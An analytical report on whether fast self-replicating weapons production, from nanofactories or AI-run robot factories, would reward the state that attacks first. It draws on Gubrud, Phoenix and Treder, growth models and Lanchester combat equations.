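# First-mover advantage under fast weapons production: does whoever attacks first win?

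## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Several writers on future weapons expect that states will one day own factories that can build more factories, so that military strength grows by doubling. A small difference in timing could then become a large difference in force. Theorists disagree about whether such technology would give an advantage to the state that attacks first.

Suppose two states, A and B, are the same size and have equal supplies of metal, energy and land. Both know how to build a weapons factory whose machines can together make every machine in the factory. A starts its first factory thirty days before B starts an identical one. If the machinery doubles every ten days, A has eight factories when B has one. Both then double at the same pace, so A keeps eight times as many factories as B. If each side puts the same share of its output into weapons, A's new forces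 are also eight times B's.

Some people conclude from a case like this that whoever attacks first wins. A can attack while its margin is wide. B can make the same calculation, and may decide that its only chance is to bomb A's factories in the opening days, before A has much of a margin. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, suggested that even an imbalance of a few to one might be enough to ensure that a first strike succeeds.

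A is the *leader* and B the *laggard*. A's *head start* is how much earlier it begins fast production than B, here thirty days. The *doubling time* is how long a side's stock of weapons, or of the machines that make them, takes to double, here ten days. The *force ratio* is the leader's usable forces divided by the laggard's, here eight. A tank that cannot reach the war, for example, is not usable. The *production ceiling* is the level at which materials, energy or land stop the doubling. A reaches its ceiling first, and B can then catch up if its own ceiling is as high.

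A head start can also shrink early on through *technology diffusion*, the spread of a leader's technology to others by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery. Suppose B does not know how to build the factory at first, but its spies bring home A's plans seven days after A starts, and B starts at once. The seven-day head start reduces the force ratio from eight to about 1.6. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, writes more generally that rapid diffusion may reduce first-mover advantages, depending on the forces and postures of the states involved.

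The factory in the example is a case of *self-replicating production*, in which a set of machines can together make all the machines in the set. No single machine has to copy itself. Gubrud had in mind mainly *molecular manufacturing*, a proposed technology that would use tiny self-copying machines to build products from molecules. More recent writers start from robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, describe robot factories that build more and better robot factories. They use *industrial explosion* to mean ever faster physical growth once AI-directed machines make more machines without human labour. They expect it to progress from AI directing human workers, through fully automated physical labour, to nanotechnology, and they think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*,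 discuss the case for a doubling every week. The ten days in the example are therefore within the range that people seriously propose, though not necessarily likely.

### Building first and attacking first

In this debate, "first mover" can mean the first state to start building or the first to attack, and it is easy to confuse the two.

Writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual work that people do) tend to use "first-mover advantage" to mean the advantage of getting the technology first, not of attacking first. Mitre (2025) used the term this way in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, telling a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing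 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain a huge and lasting lead over its rivals, which they also call a first-mover advantage.

Students of war have long distinguished between readying forces first and attacking first. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his lecture notes for an MIT course, Van Evera calls the benefits of these a first-mobilisation advantage and a first-strike advantage. He regards both as dangerous. He also points out that if a state gains by moving first, its opponent gains by moving before it does.

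An advantage in building weapons does not by itself give an advantage in attacking first. Suppose A has its eightfold lead, but B has hidden its few weapons so well that a surprise attack would destroy none of them. A may well win a long war by weight of numbers, but it would win that war even if B fired first, so attacking first gives A no advantage. Now suppose A and B started building on the same day, have equal forces, and keep their weapons in the open, a minute's flight apart. Neither has an advantage in building, but whichever attacks first could destroy most of the other's force, and with it the other's chance of winning.

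This leaves a gap between the original case and its conclusion. A head start gives A more weapons, but the argument also needs a reason why using them first is better than keeping them. Thomas Schelling's model of surprise attack provides such a reason, which is that each side may strike because it fears that the other is about to.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of stability

A state that strikes first out of fear may be making either a pre-emptive or a preventive attack. A *pre-emptive attack* is one a state makes because it believes the enemy is about to attack, and it wants to shoot first in a war it thinks is imminent. For example, B sees A fuelling its missiles and fires before A can launch them. A *preventive attack* is one a state makes because it expects the enemy to be stronger later, and it would rather fight now. For example, B sees A building its first factory and bombs it, though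 B sees no sign that A is about to attack.

Van Evera lists one motive for war that doesn't involve fear. In what he calls opportunistic war, a state attacks because it expects to win and wants the gains. A has eight times B's forces, so it would not usually have much reason to think B was about to attack. If A starts a war, its motive is more likely to be opportunity or prevention. A might attack preventively if it is nearing its production ceiling and expects B to catch up.

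Strategists also use two notions of stability, which correspond fairly well to building first and attacking first. *Arms-race stability* means that neither side gains much from a sudden build-up. For example, A has little reason to surge if B can match each new batch of A's missiles before it makes a difference. *Crisis stability* means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Chyba illustrates it with missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. The enemy has a reason to attack such a missile first if it is in a silo they can hit, because one or two incoming warheads could destroy many. That incentive is much weaker if the missile is on a submarine the enemy cannot find.

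Chyba ties crisis stability to nuclear weapons, and he counts escalation through false information or a breakdown in command as a failure of it. This report applies the term to all weapons but considers only the gain from striking first. By these definitions, the scenario puts A and B in an unstable arms race, since every ten days of delay puts a side behind by another factor of two. Whether they are also unstable in a crisis depends on where they keep their weapons and how well the weapons could survive a surprise attack.

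### Surviving a first strike, and dominating the world

Nuclear strategists classify strikes by target. Van Evera's *Weapons of Mass Destruction and World Politics* calls an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, such as a salvo against missile silos, *counterforce*. Its purpose is to take away the enemy's power to punish. An attack on the enemy's society, such as a warhead aimed at a capital city, is *countervalue*. A *second-strike capability* is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation after absorbing a first strike. A state has this capability if its submarines can still destroy the attacker's cities after all its silos have been destroyed.

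A first strike meant to disarm a nuclear rival therefore has to be a nearly perfect counterforce strike. Destroying the rival's cities would leave its submarines intact.

Factories don't fit neatly into this division. Van Evera groups industry with population, among the things a countervalue strike would destroy. That makes sense if the war will end before the factories' output could affect it. But a factory that doubles in ten days will produce next month's army, so attacking it partly serves the same purpose as attacking forces. The distinction between forces and cities is still useful for a race of this kind, but a leader's most valuable target may belong partly to both categories.

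The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A state that could disarm every rival at once and stop them all from rearming would have it. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the threat of destruction. A force ratio of eight may therefore fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. A could beat B's army in the field and still be unable to stop B's submarines from destroying A's cities, and A would also have to contend with the rest of the world.

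### How this differs from an ordinary arms race

In an ordinary arms race, states add weapons at a roughly steady rate, so a late start matters less over time. Suppose each side builds 100 tanks a month and A again starts a month early. On the day B begins, A has 100 tanks and B has none. A year later, A has 1,300 and B has 1,200. The gap is still 100 tanks, but the force ratio has fallen to about 1.08 and continues to fall.

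In the doubling race, the ratio between A and B stays at eight to one while the absolute gap grows. A month after B begins, A has 64 factories and B has eight, a gap of 56. A month later, A has 512 and B has 64, a gap of 448. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* likewise notes that countries whose economies grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. It also considers superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. A leader on such a path would pull further ahead in relative terms, even if its rival followed the same path a little later. The ten-day example assumes the milder case of ordinary doubling.

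In the steady race, a government that argues for ten days about whether to respond loses about 33 tanks, while in the doubling race it loses half its relative strength. A count of existing weapons is also a much weaker guide to the danger in the doubling race, because a state with a small arsenal and working factories may be a month away from a very large arsenal.

There is also a difference in what the two sides are racing for. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, separate quantitative races, in which states accumulate arms while the technology stays fixed, from races to be first with a powerful new technology. They argue that the rewards of a technology race may be inordinately large, with sudden jumps in power for the winner. In their model the chance that a state wins depends on its lead in performance, $d$, and on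 a number $m$ that they call *decisiveness*:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-md}}$$

When $m$ is zero, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever the lead. The higher $m$ is, the more decisive the race and the more a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 on the model's scale gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 73 per cent when $m$ is 10 and over 99 per cent when $m$ is 50.

In this model, "winning" means getting the technology first, so decisiveness describes building rather than attacking. The claim that the first attacker wins also requires high decisiveness in war, meaning that a given force ratio readily turns into victory. A race in self-replicating factories begins as a technology race to build the first one. It then becomes a quantity race, but unlike in an ordinary quantity race, the quantities double.

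### Four views and three questions of fact

People who accept all these definitions still reach four different views of what would happen.

- **Whoever attacks first wins.** The head start produces a large force ratio, and a sudden attack turns it into victory before the other side can catch up.
- **The leader can win without attacking.** Forethought considers whether a country could outgrow the rest of the world economically, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without aggression.
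- **Nuclear weapons keep a first strike from paying.** A laggard with a second-strike capability can still inflict unacceptable damage, however many factories the leader has.
- **The side falling behind is the likelier attacker.** Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state's rivals may attack to stop a shift in power before it happens. The papers in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise take up the possibility that the greatest risks come in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

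Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how fast weapons production can double. If doubling takes two years, a month's head start gives a lead of about three per cent, and a rival has time to respond. The second is whether large numbers of cheap weapons favour attack or defence. An eightfold lead matters much less if a defender can hold with a tenth of the attacker's force. The third is how states behave when they hold a lead or see a rival gaining one. A leader that could win by attacking may still choose not to, and a state that is falling behind may wait too long to strike, even with strong reasons to act early.

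## The case that whoever attacks first wins

The argument began with people thinking about nanotechnology. The engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced general readers to molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986), whose chapter "Engines of Destruction" covers the technology's use for war and oppression. Drexler argued that a state with *assemblers*, his name for the technology's tiny self-copying machines, could make advanced weapons quickly, easily and in vast numbers, so the first state to have assemblers might soon hold a decisive force. He also thought such machines would give a conqueror more than nuclear weapons do, because a swarm of them could infiltrate, seize and police a city that a bomb could only destroy.

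Much of Drexler's concern was about who would get assemblers first. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, asked what would happen once two hostile states both had them. His *Nanotechnology and International Security* warns about first strikes and doesn't recommend one, but it contains most of the steps needed to argue for striking first.

### A build-up that takes a day

Gubrud assumes two rivals with roughly equal technology and resources. He supposes that assemblers could copy themselves in perhaps fifteen minutes and would multiply within hours until they ran short of energy or the light elements they are made of. They would then build a second set of machines, which would either make the finished weapons or assemble themselves into weapons. The whole build-up, from the first copies to an arsenal limited only by raw materials and energy, might take as little as a day.

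He adds that early systems would probably be slower and would need special raw materials and facilities such as vats of fluid. The fifteen-minute figure is a guess about a mature technology, and nobody has built even a slow version.

Gubrud estimates that each generation of copying a side misses roughly doubles its disadvantage, so even a short delay can leave it far behind. Suppose A's assemblers start copying, and B's government spends an hour, or four generations, confirming the intelligence before it responds. A's force is then about sixteen times the size of B's. Gubrud thinks a large imbalance might let the stronger side strike with impunity.

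A's margin would not last, because with equal resources B would reach the same production ceiling about an hour later. To turn that margin into a victory, A would have to decide within a day or so, which leaves little time for diplomacy or second thoughts.

### Three pressures

Gubrud describes three pressures that such a race would create, and only two of them are pressures to attack.

Every state with assemblers would feel pressure to start building weapons before its rivals did. This pressure, called arms-race instability, can arise even if no one wants a war. A and B might both prefer to keep small forces, but each knows that the other could multiply its forces at very little cost. Gubrud thinks states would probably start cautiously and then answer each other's increases. He doubts that they would hold back for long when they could cheaply build much larger arsenals.

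A state that had started early and in secret would feel pressure to use its lead. Gubrud imagines this would be the weaker state. Suppose B has half of A's metal and energy. In an open race B would end up with half of A's forces, so it secretly starts four generations early. For a few hours B is well ahead, and then A finds out. B knows its lead is about to disappear and that it will finish behind, so it may feel compelled to attack while it can.

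An established power would feel pressure to strike a fast-rising rival. Here A has had a large arsenal for decades and sees B, which had almost nothing, doubling its forces. A is still ahead but may soon lose its lead.

Gubrud describes the established power's attack as pre-emptive, but both attacks are mainly preventive, since the attacker fears the future balance of power. The two pressures also reinforce each other. B has a reason to build in secret because A might bomb any factory it could see, and that secrecy gives A a reason to bomb early, because B might be hiding a lead.

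In both cases the attacker can be the side that expects to end up weaker, whereas in the simple picture a leader with an eightfold margin attacks because it is sure to win.

### Why the sea and orbit invite surprise attack

These two motives for attack depend on one side pulling ahead or falling behind in production. Gubrud has another argument, which would apply even if A and B had finished building and had equal forces. It concerns places that neither side owns, mainly the oceans and space near the Earth.

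Missile submarines would no longer discourage a first strike, because they could no longer hide. Gubrud expects huge numbers of tiny sensors in the water to make it impossible to conceal anything as large as a Trident submarine. Both sides would instead fill the sea with small fighting machines, and since neither could keep the other out, the two fleets would occupy the same water.

As the fleets grow, the distance from each machine to its nearest enemy falls. If the machines are scattered evenly through a volume, the typical distance is inversely proportional to the cube root of their number, so having eight times as many machines halves it. Shorter distances also reduce the *strike time*, the time a weapon takes to reach its target.

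An example from orbit shows why that helps the attacker. If opposing machines are 100 kilometres apart and fire projectiles at ten kilometres a second, the strike time is ten seconds, long enough for a radio warning to reach the whole fleet. If they are ten metres apart, the strike time is a thousandth of a second, and a radio signal travels only 300 kilometres in that time. If A attacks everywhere at the same instant, any of B's machines that is 1,000 kilometres from the nearest ally sending a warning will be hit before the warning arrives.

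Gubrud thinks A could probably send its fleet an encrypted order shortly before attacking. B could program its machines to hit back automatically as soon as they detected an ambush, but the alarm would travel somewhat slower than light because each machine would have to process and relay it. Gubrud thinks the danger is greater in orbit than at sea, because weapons in space could include beams that travel at or near the speed of light.

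Rivals that share a land border are a milder case. Missiles stationed at the border could reach the enemy's strongholds within minutes, so each side might fear a huge attack unless it struck first. But building more missiles wouldn't shorten the distance to those strongholds, so the strike time would be very short without approaching zero.

Here the advantage comes from attacking first rather than from building first, though how much it helps is less clear. If A's surprise attack destroys half of B's fleet before B can fire, A has a two-to-one advantage in that sea, but B still has its territory, its factories and any nuclear weapons it keeps at home. Gubrud suggests that a commander might attack only in the contested zones, trusting mutual deterrence to protect both homelands. The advantage also depends on the two fleets mixing, which states could agree to prevent.

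### Production run by AI

Molecular manufacturing may never work, but Gubrud thought advanced artificial intelligence could lead to essentially the same dilemmas without it. He meant systems that could do the work of a human brain in almost any phase of industry or war, from running a mine to planning a battle. They would not need to be conscious or resemble people.

Gubrud reasons that people, more than materials or technology, determine the scale of production. Workers and engineers get tired, make mistakes and go home, and it takes about twenty years to raise and educate each new one. A factory could copy a trained AI as fast as it could make the computers to run it. Once AI can do all the work, a production system can by definition make more of itself, although Gubrud expected ordinary bulk manufacturing to copy itself much more slowly than assemblers would.

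Full automation would also remove a political constraint. People sometimes refuse to be forced into senseless wars or to bear the burden of an arms race. A fully automated military would act without delay or internal resistance.

Gubrud thought the worst case was for assemblers to arrive at the same time as human-level AI or after it. AI systems doing the design work could then get from the first working assembler to finished weapons very quickly. If assemblers came first, he thought, the world would have a better chance to absorb the implications of self-copying factories. AI has since advanced a great deal while assemblers remain hypothetical, so if assemblers arrive at all, the order he feared now looks more likely.

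### Gubrud's doubts

Gubrud didn't expect any state to gain a lasting one-sided lead. He thought an early lead would be very expensive, so even an all-out American programme would put the United States at most a few years ahead. The industry would probably develop in several countries at once, and those behind would rush to catch up. A country that did get well ahead would have those few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any competitor from rising.

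He also doubted that it would attack. He thought that nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined, and that even then politicians might not have the nerve to attack a large nuclear arsenal. The leaders of a democracy, he thought, would probably recoil from starting even a non-nuclear war against a large country that had not provoked them.

But Gubrud thought the nuclear deterrent could weaken. A state with assemblers might dig shelters for its whole population within days and build interceptors in almost any number. It might also send insect-sized machines to disable the enemy's missiles before a war began. The enemy could respond by building more warheads, perhaps millions of them. Gubrud writes at one point that nuclear weapons "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent", but in his conclusion he writes that deterrence will become obsolete. He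 doesn't fully reconcile the two claims. He probably thought deterrence might hold for some time but that depending on it would be reckless.

His doubts weaken the claim that a leader would win more than the claim that there would be a war. He considered a decisive lead implausible, but he thought rivals would fear one anyway, and he called that fear the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. B could attack A for fear of a lead that A would never have had.

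### Inspection before the build-up

Gubrud proposed preventing the race from starting. He accepted that a ban on using assemblers to make weapons sounds impossible to verify. But the main danger came from the quantity of weapons, and he thought inspectors could verify that a country was not mass-producing them or preparing facilities to do so. States would let their treaty partners install monitoring equipment on their territory. They would have to arrange this in peacetime, because a country that felt threatened would probably withdraw from a weak agreement in a crisis.

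He also wanted states to agree to ban weapons in orbit and ground-based targeting of objects in space, and to settle who owns the resources of the sea and of space before anyone can exploit them. He wanted nuclear disarmament to continue, even though he thought nuclear weapons might stabilize the confrontation he feared. He saw an integrated international security system as the only way to avoid the next world war.

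The weak point in this plan is time, because if a full build-up takes a day, governments have only a few hours to respond even when their inspectors find a violation on the first morning. Monitoring would work much better against the slower early systems, which need special facilities and special raw materials.

### What later writers changed

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, co-founders of a think tank called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, took up the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They replaced loose assemblers with the *nanofactory*, a computer-controlled machine weighing a kilogram or more that could make its own weight in products, including another nanofactory, in hours. They estimated that a nanofactory and all its supporting equipment might double in as little as a few days, but called this speculative without detailed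 designs.

If doubling takes three days rather than fifteen minutes, an hour's hesitation leaves B only about one per cent behind. But Phoenix and Treder's chapter considers a longer head start, in which one side gets the technology months before the other. Gubrud's two rivals both have the technology, and one begins its build-up slightly earlier. Phoenix and Treder think even a few months could be decisive. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), a factory that copied itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month.

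Gubrud expected several countries to develop the technology at about the same time, so that none would get that far ahead. Phoenix and Treder reply that this is unclear. Phoenix later told GiveWell how a lead might arise. A government could run a secret programme, perhaps for as little as ten years, and prepare its designs in advance so that it could use each new tool as soon as it worked. The programme might not need the most famous physicists and chemists, so outsiders might not notice anyone missing from the journals.

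Phoenix and Treder argue that a leader could infer that it was first. Suppose every government believes that the first to build a nanofactory should attack at once. If government A builds one and has not been attacked, it can conclude that it is first, because any earlier builder would already have struck. A also knows that its lead is temporary, which Phoenix and Treder think would encourage it to strike immediately.

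The inference depends on the belief behind it being correct. If B built its own factory a month earlier and chose to wait, the lack of an attack doesn't show that A is ahead, and A would be attacking a state with a month's head start. Phoenix and Treder are themselves cautious, writing that a leader that tried to secure its position by force might succeed, but that if it failed it could bring on the escalating war it had wanted to avoid.

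They also doubt that the mutual deterrence of the Cold War would work in a world with nanofactories. Two large powers with visible arsenals could reach a rough balance, but with nanofactories there might be many competitors whose strength could change quickly. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, argues that once a state had approved a design it could produce vast numbers of weapons overnight, so its neighbours could hardly know how much force they might soon face. He allows that this uncertainty could make states more careful as well as more tempted to strike.

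The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that Phoenix expected some kind of international administration would probably be needed. By 2014 he had changed his mind. He told GiveWell that open development by hobbyists and academics now seemed to him safer than a secret government project, because it would be more gradual and any one country would be less likely to get far enough ahead to set off a crisis.

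The physicist Jürgen Altmann came to the subject from arms control. In the summary of a lecture, Altmann (2005) names the same two dangers in molecular nanotechnology as Gubrud does: a race in autonomous military production and pressure for pre-emptive attack. He contributed mostly to the remedy, calling for *preventive arms control*, meaning limits that states agree on before the weapons exist, with general and specific rules and adequate verification. According to a review in Forum on Physics & Society, his book examines military uses of nanotechnology by type and suggests how to outlaw the worst of them while leaving alone helpful devices and products already in use. Governments could begin on this plan without first building the global security system that Gubrud ultimately thought necessary.

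Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, think that fears of such an arms race may be overstated. They point out that only ten states have built nuclear weapons and only two of those ran an open-ended race. No comparable race has occurred in chemical or biological weapons. They also expect states to use the technology mainly for precise weapons, which might help Russia and the United States give up their nuclear weapons.

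The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nuclear weapons are expensive, slow to build and fairly easy to track. Phoenix and Treder expect nanofactories to be none of these. Chemical weapons are a better comparison, because they are much cheaper, yet most states have done without them. Nuclear disarmament could make a first strike more tempting, since it would remove the deterrent that made Gubrud doubt whether a leader would attack.

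### The argument in five premises

None of these writers claims outright that whoever attacks first wins. To reach that conclusion from what they do claim, one needs five premises.

1. **Doubling times are short.** The leader's forces must multiply several times before its rival can respond. Minutes would do, and so would days if the head start lasted months.
2. **The rival cannot see the build-up or catch up in time.** Secrecy could achieve this, and so could a technical lead that the rival cannot copy quickly. If the rival notices at once and has the same machines, the leader's margin stays small.
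3. **Numbers decide battles.** Gubrud's suggestion that a few-to-one advantage might be enough depends on this. Phoenix and Treder expect software to take most of the work of developing smart weapons, so a leader might have a great many machines that fight badly.
4. **A strike can disarm.** The attacker must destroy the rival's means of retaliation and also its means of rebuilding. Phoenix told GiveWell that he thought nanofactories would be much easier to use for attack than to defend against, but a successful attack may still leave some of the enemy's weapons intact.
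5. **War costs less than the attacker gains.** Phoenix and Treder argue that robot soldiers would spare the attacker's own people and that fast production would let the victor rebuild quickly. A few surviving nuclear weapons could still make the cost unacceptable.

The second and fourth premises are hard to reconcile. Phoenix and Treder suggest that someone could smuggle a starter nanofactory more easily than a stick of gum, then use it to build larger ones. That would help a leader hide its build-up, but it would help the victim just as much, because an attacker that destroyed every factory it could find might still miss a hidden one. At one doubling a day, that factory could become more than a thousand in ten days.

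## How a head start becomes a force ratio

A hidden factory is a threat only if its production has time to double, and a head start is worth more the faster production doubles. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own illustrations. They use round numbers, not estimates of how fast real factories could double.

Suppose A starts with $S$ weapons and its stock doubles every $T$ months. After $t$ months it has $S \times 2^{t/T}$ weapons. B starts $H$ months later with the same number of weapons and the same doubling time, so it has $S \times 2^{(t-H)/T}$. Dividing A's stock by B's gives the force ratio:

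$$\text{force ratio} = \frac{S \times 2^{t/T}}{S \times 2^{(t-H)/T}} = 2^{H/T}$$

The date $t$ cancels out, so all that matters is how many doublings fit into the head start. Gubrud's estimate that each missed generation of copying doubles a side's disadvantage is the case where $H$ equals $T$. A head start of three months gives very different ratios depending on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Force ratio |
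|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.125 | 1.09 |
| One year | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| One month | 3 | 8 |
| One week | 13 | 8,192 |

When doubling is fast, a small error in estimating the doubling time causes a large error in the estimated force ratio. If A's machines double every ten days and B's spies think the doubling time is a week, B will overestimate A's advantage by a factor of about fifteen.

Once both sides are doubling, the ratio between them stays the same but the absolute gap grows, which matters when a task needs a fixed number of weapons. Suppose each side starts with 100 weapons and doubles monthly. If A needs 10,000 more weapons than B to conquer and police B's territory, its eightfold ratio won't be enough until about month 7.

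The formula also holds only if both sides grow equally fast. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud calls exactly matched technologies unrealistic, since one side's machines would copy themselves faster than the other's. If A starts three months earlier and doubles every month, but B doubles about every 23 days, B catches up by about month 12 and then pulls ahead.

The two sides may also use their factories differently. Suppose A has eight times as many factories as B but puts a tenth of their output into weapons, while B puts in eight-tenths. For the moment, both produce weapons at the same rate. A is using the rest of its output to build factories, so it will be much stronger later, but it is more exposed now than you would expect from its number of factories.

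### Old weapons delay the lead

States would already have weapons when this race starts. Suppose A and B each hold 10,000 older weapons, and each side's new production line starts with 100 weapons and doubles its total every month. At month 3, when B's line opens, A has 10,800 weapons and B has 10,100, a ratio of only 1.07. By month 10, A has 112,400 and B has 22,800, a ratio of about 4.9. The ratio gets close to eight only when the old weapons are a small part of both arsenals.

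The side that starts later can stay ahead for some time if it has a larger old arsenal. If B had 20,000 old weapons and A had 10,000, A would not overtake B until nearly month 7, despite its three-month head start. B could probably see that it would lose its lead.

A small new production line can overtake a huge existing stock if it doubles enough times. Forethought imagines a company that owns a trillion dollars' worth of self-copying machinery in a world with about 400 trillion dollars' worth of other productive capital. If the machinery doubled every month, the company would have 512 trillion dollars' worth after nine months.

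### A ceiling closes the leader's window

This example leaves out the old weapons for now and assumes that each side's production ceiling is 1,000 times its starting stock. With monthly doubling, A reaches its ceiling at about month 10. Until then the ratio is eight. B keeps doubling, so the ratio falls to about 3.9 at month 11 and 2.0 at month 12, and by about month 13 the two sides are equal.

Growth would probably slow before it stopped, as the best ores and sites ran out. If growth follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens gradually towards the ceiling, the ratio is already down to about 4.5 at month 10. B also takes longer to catch up, and the ratio is still about 1.8 at month 13.

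The ceiling also limits how large the ratio can get. With weekly doubling, A reaches its ceiling after ten weeks, three weeks before B starts. When B starts, A's advantage is therefore 1,000 to one, not the 8,192 in the table, and B catches up by about week 23. Faster doubling gives A a larger advantage for a shorter time.

A has even less time if both sides have old weapons and there is a limit on how many new ones they can build. Suppose each side has 10,000 old weapons, and its stock of new ones doubles monthly from 100 to a maximum of 100,000. The ratio then peaks at just under five around month 10 and stays above three to one for less than three months. A leader that wanted to attack with a wide margin would have to time its attack quite precisely.

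If B's territory has twice the materials and energy of A's, B will overtake A and finish with twice A's forces. A could keep its lead by taking more resources while it is still ahead. Gubrud expects rivals to compete for extra material in the oceans and in space once they approach the limits of their own territory.

### When growth speeds up

So far the doubling time has been constant. Forethought models superexponential growth, in which each doubling is faster than the one before, with a hyperbolic equation:

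$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $Y(t)$ is its output after time $t$, and $k$ sets how strongly the growth rate depends on output. The growth rate is $k$ times current output, so a country that doubles its output also doubles its growth rate. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes six and the third takes three. The equation would then give infinite output at month 24, so it can describe growth only until some limit slows it.

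Suppose A and B both follow this path, and B starts three months after A. If $t^*$ is the date at which A's output would become infinite, the ratio of A's output to B's works out as

$$\text{ratio} = 1 + \frac{H}{t^* - t}$$

At month 12 the ratio is 1.25, close to the 1.19 that a steady one-year doubling time would give. It reaches two at month 21 and four at month 23, and passes eight about two weeks before month 24. If output were capped at 1,000 times its starting level, the ratio would be about 126 when A reached the cap, and B would catch up three months later. For most of the race, B would see a modest gap and might reasonably think it had plenty of time.

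Forethought applies the equation to countries that start at the same time but differ in size, and the larger one again pulls ahead. If A begins with twice B's output, B's output grows by only a third while A's doubles, so the ratio rises from two to three. This simple version leaves out trade and technology diffusion, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth much.

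### What a force ratio is worth in battle

An eightfold advantage sounds decisive, but its value depends on how the two forces fight. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published simple equations for the rate at which two forces destroy each other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of units left on each side, and let $a$ and $b$ be their *effectiveness*, the number of enemy units that each unit destroys per hour. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, then

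$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant. If this quantity is positive at the start, only B can run out of units, so A wins. A side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, so this result is called the *square law*. Numbers are squared because a side with twice as many units fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

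Under the *linear law*, by contrast, strength is effectiveness times numbers. Lanchester had in mind hand-to-hand fighting, where soldiers at the back can't reach the enemy. The law also describes artillery firing blindly into an area, because each shell hits fewer targets when they are spread more thinly.

If both sides' units are equally effective and the loser fights until it has no units left, a winner that starts with a force ratio of $R$ keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1 - 1/R^2}$ of its force under the square law and $1 - 1/R$ under the linear law.

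| Force ratio | Winner keeps, square law | Winner keeps, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 40% | 8% |
| 1.19 | 54% | 16% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% |
| 8 | 99% | 88% |

How much better a small force must be to make up for its size also depends on which law applies. A side outnumbered eight to one needs units 64 times as effective to fight to a draw under the square law, but only eight times as effective under the linear law. If A has many machines that fight badly, it may therefore do well in an open battle but much worse against an enemy that hides.

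In MacKay's example, a red force has twice as many units as a green force, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins if everyone fights at once, because two squared is more than three. But if green can split red into two halves and fight them one after the other, green wins with nearly 60 per cent of its units left. A leader therefore gets the full value of its numbers only if all its units can fight at the same time.

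MacKay also shows how a small, highly effective force can escape the square law for a while. If green faces a huge number of inferior red units, most red units may be unable to get a shot, while green has no trouble finding targets. The early part of the battle may then be closer to the linear law, even though both sides aim their fire. This could matter in a race between factories, since the leader might produce more drones than it could use over one battlefield.

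### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law's best-known success is Iwo Jima, a small island that American marines took from the Japanese in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 re-test found an $R^2$ of 0.99 for the square law. $R^2$ measures how well a model matches the data, where one is a perfect match and zero is no better than guessing the average for every day. The linear law scored 0.90 in the same re-test, so even this battle does not distinguish very sharply between the two.

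The square law predicted losses poorly at Kursk, the huge tank battle of 1943. Liang and colleagues used it to predict each day's losses from earlier days of the battle. In every version they tried, its $R^2$ was negative for both armies, which means that guessing the average daily loss would have been more accurate.

Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently beat the others. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the Ardennes fighting. Lucas and Turkes add that, with the right coefficients, all the basic laws give about the same result. A historian can use data from the battle to find those coefficients, but a government deciding whether to attack has to choose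 a law beforehand, and the linear and square laws give very different casualties when one side outnumbers the other two to one.

*Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) found that the best-fitting model for the fighting between mid-August and the end of October 1940 made both sides' losses depend on the number of German sorties. British losses rose slightly faster than German sorties, and German losses slightly more slowly. In that model, extra British sorties did not increase German losses, whereas under the square law they should have been the main cause of them.

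Numbers may count for even less than the linear law implies. MacKay reports Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, in which a side's losses depended more on its own numbers than on the enemy's. Hartley's figures imply that fighting strength is proportional to numbers raised to the power of about 0.7. A winner that started with a two-to-one advantage would then keep only about a quarter of its force, and one that started with eight to one would keep about two-thirds.

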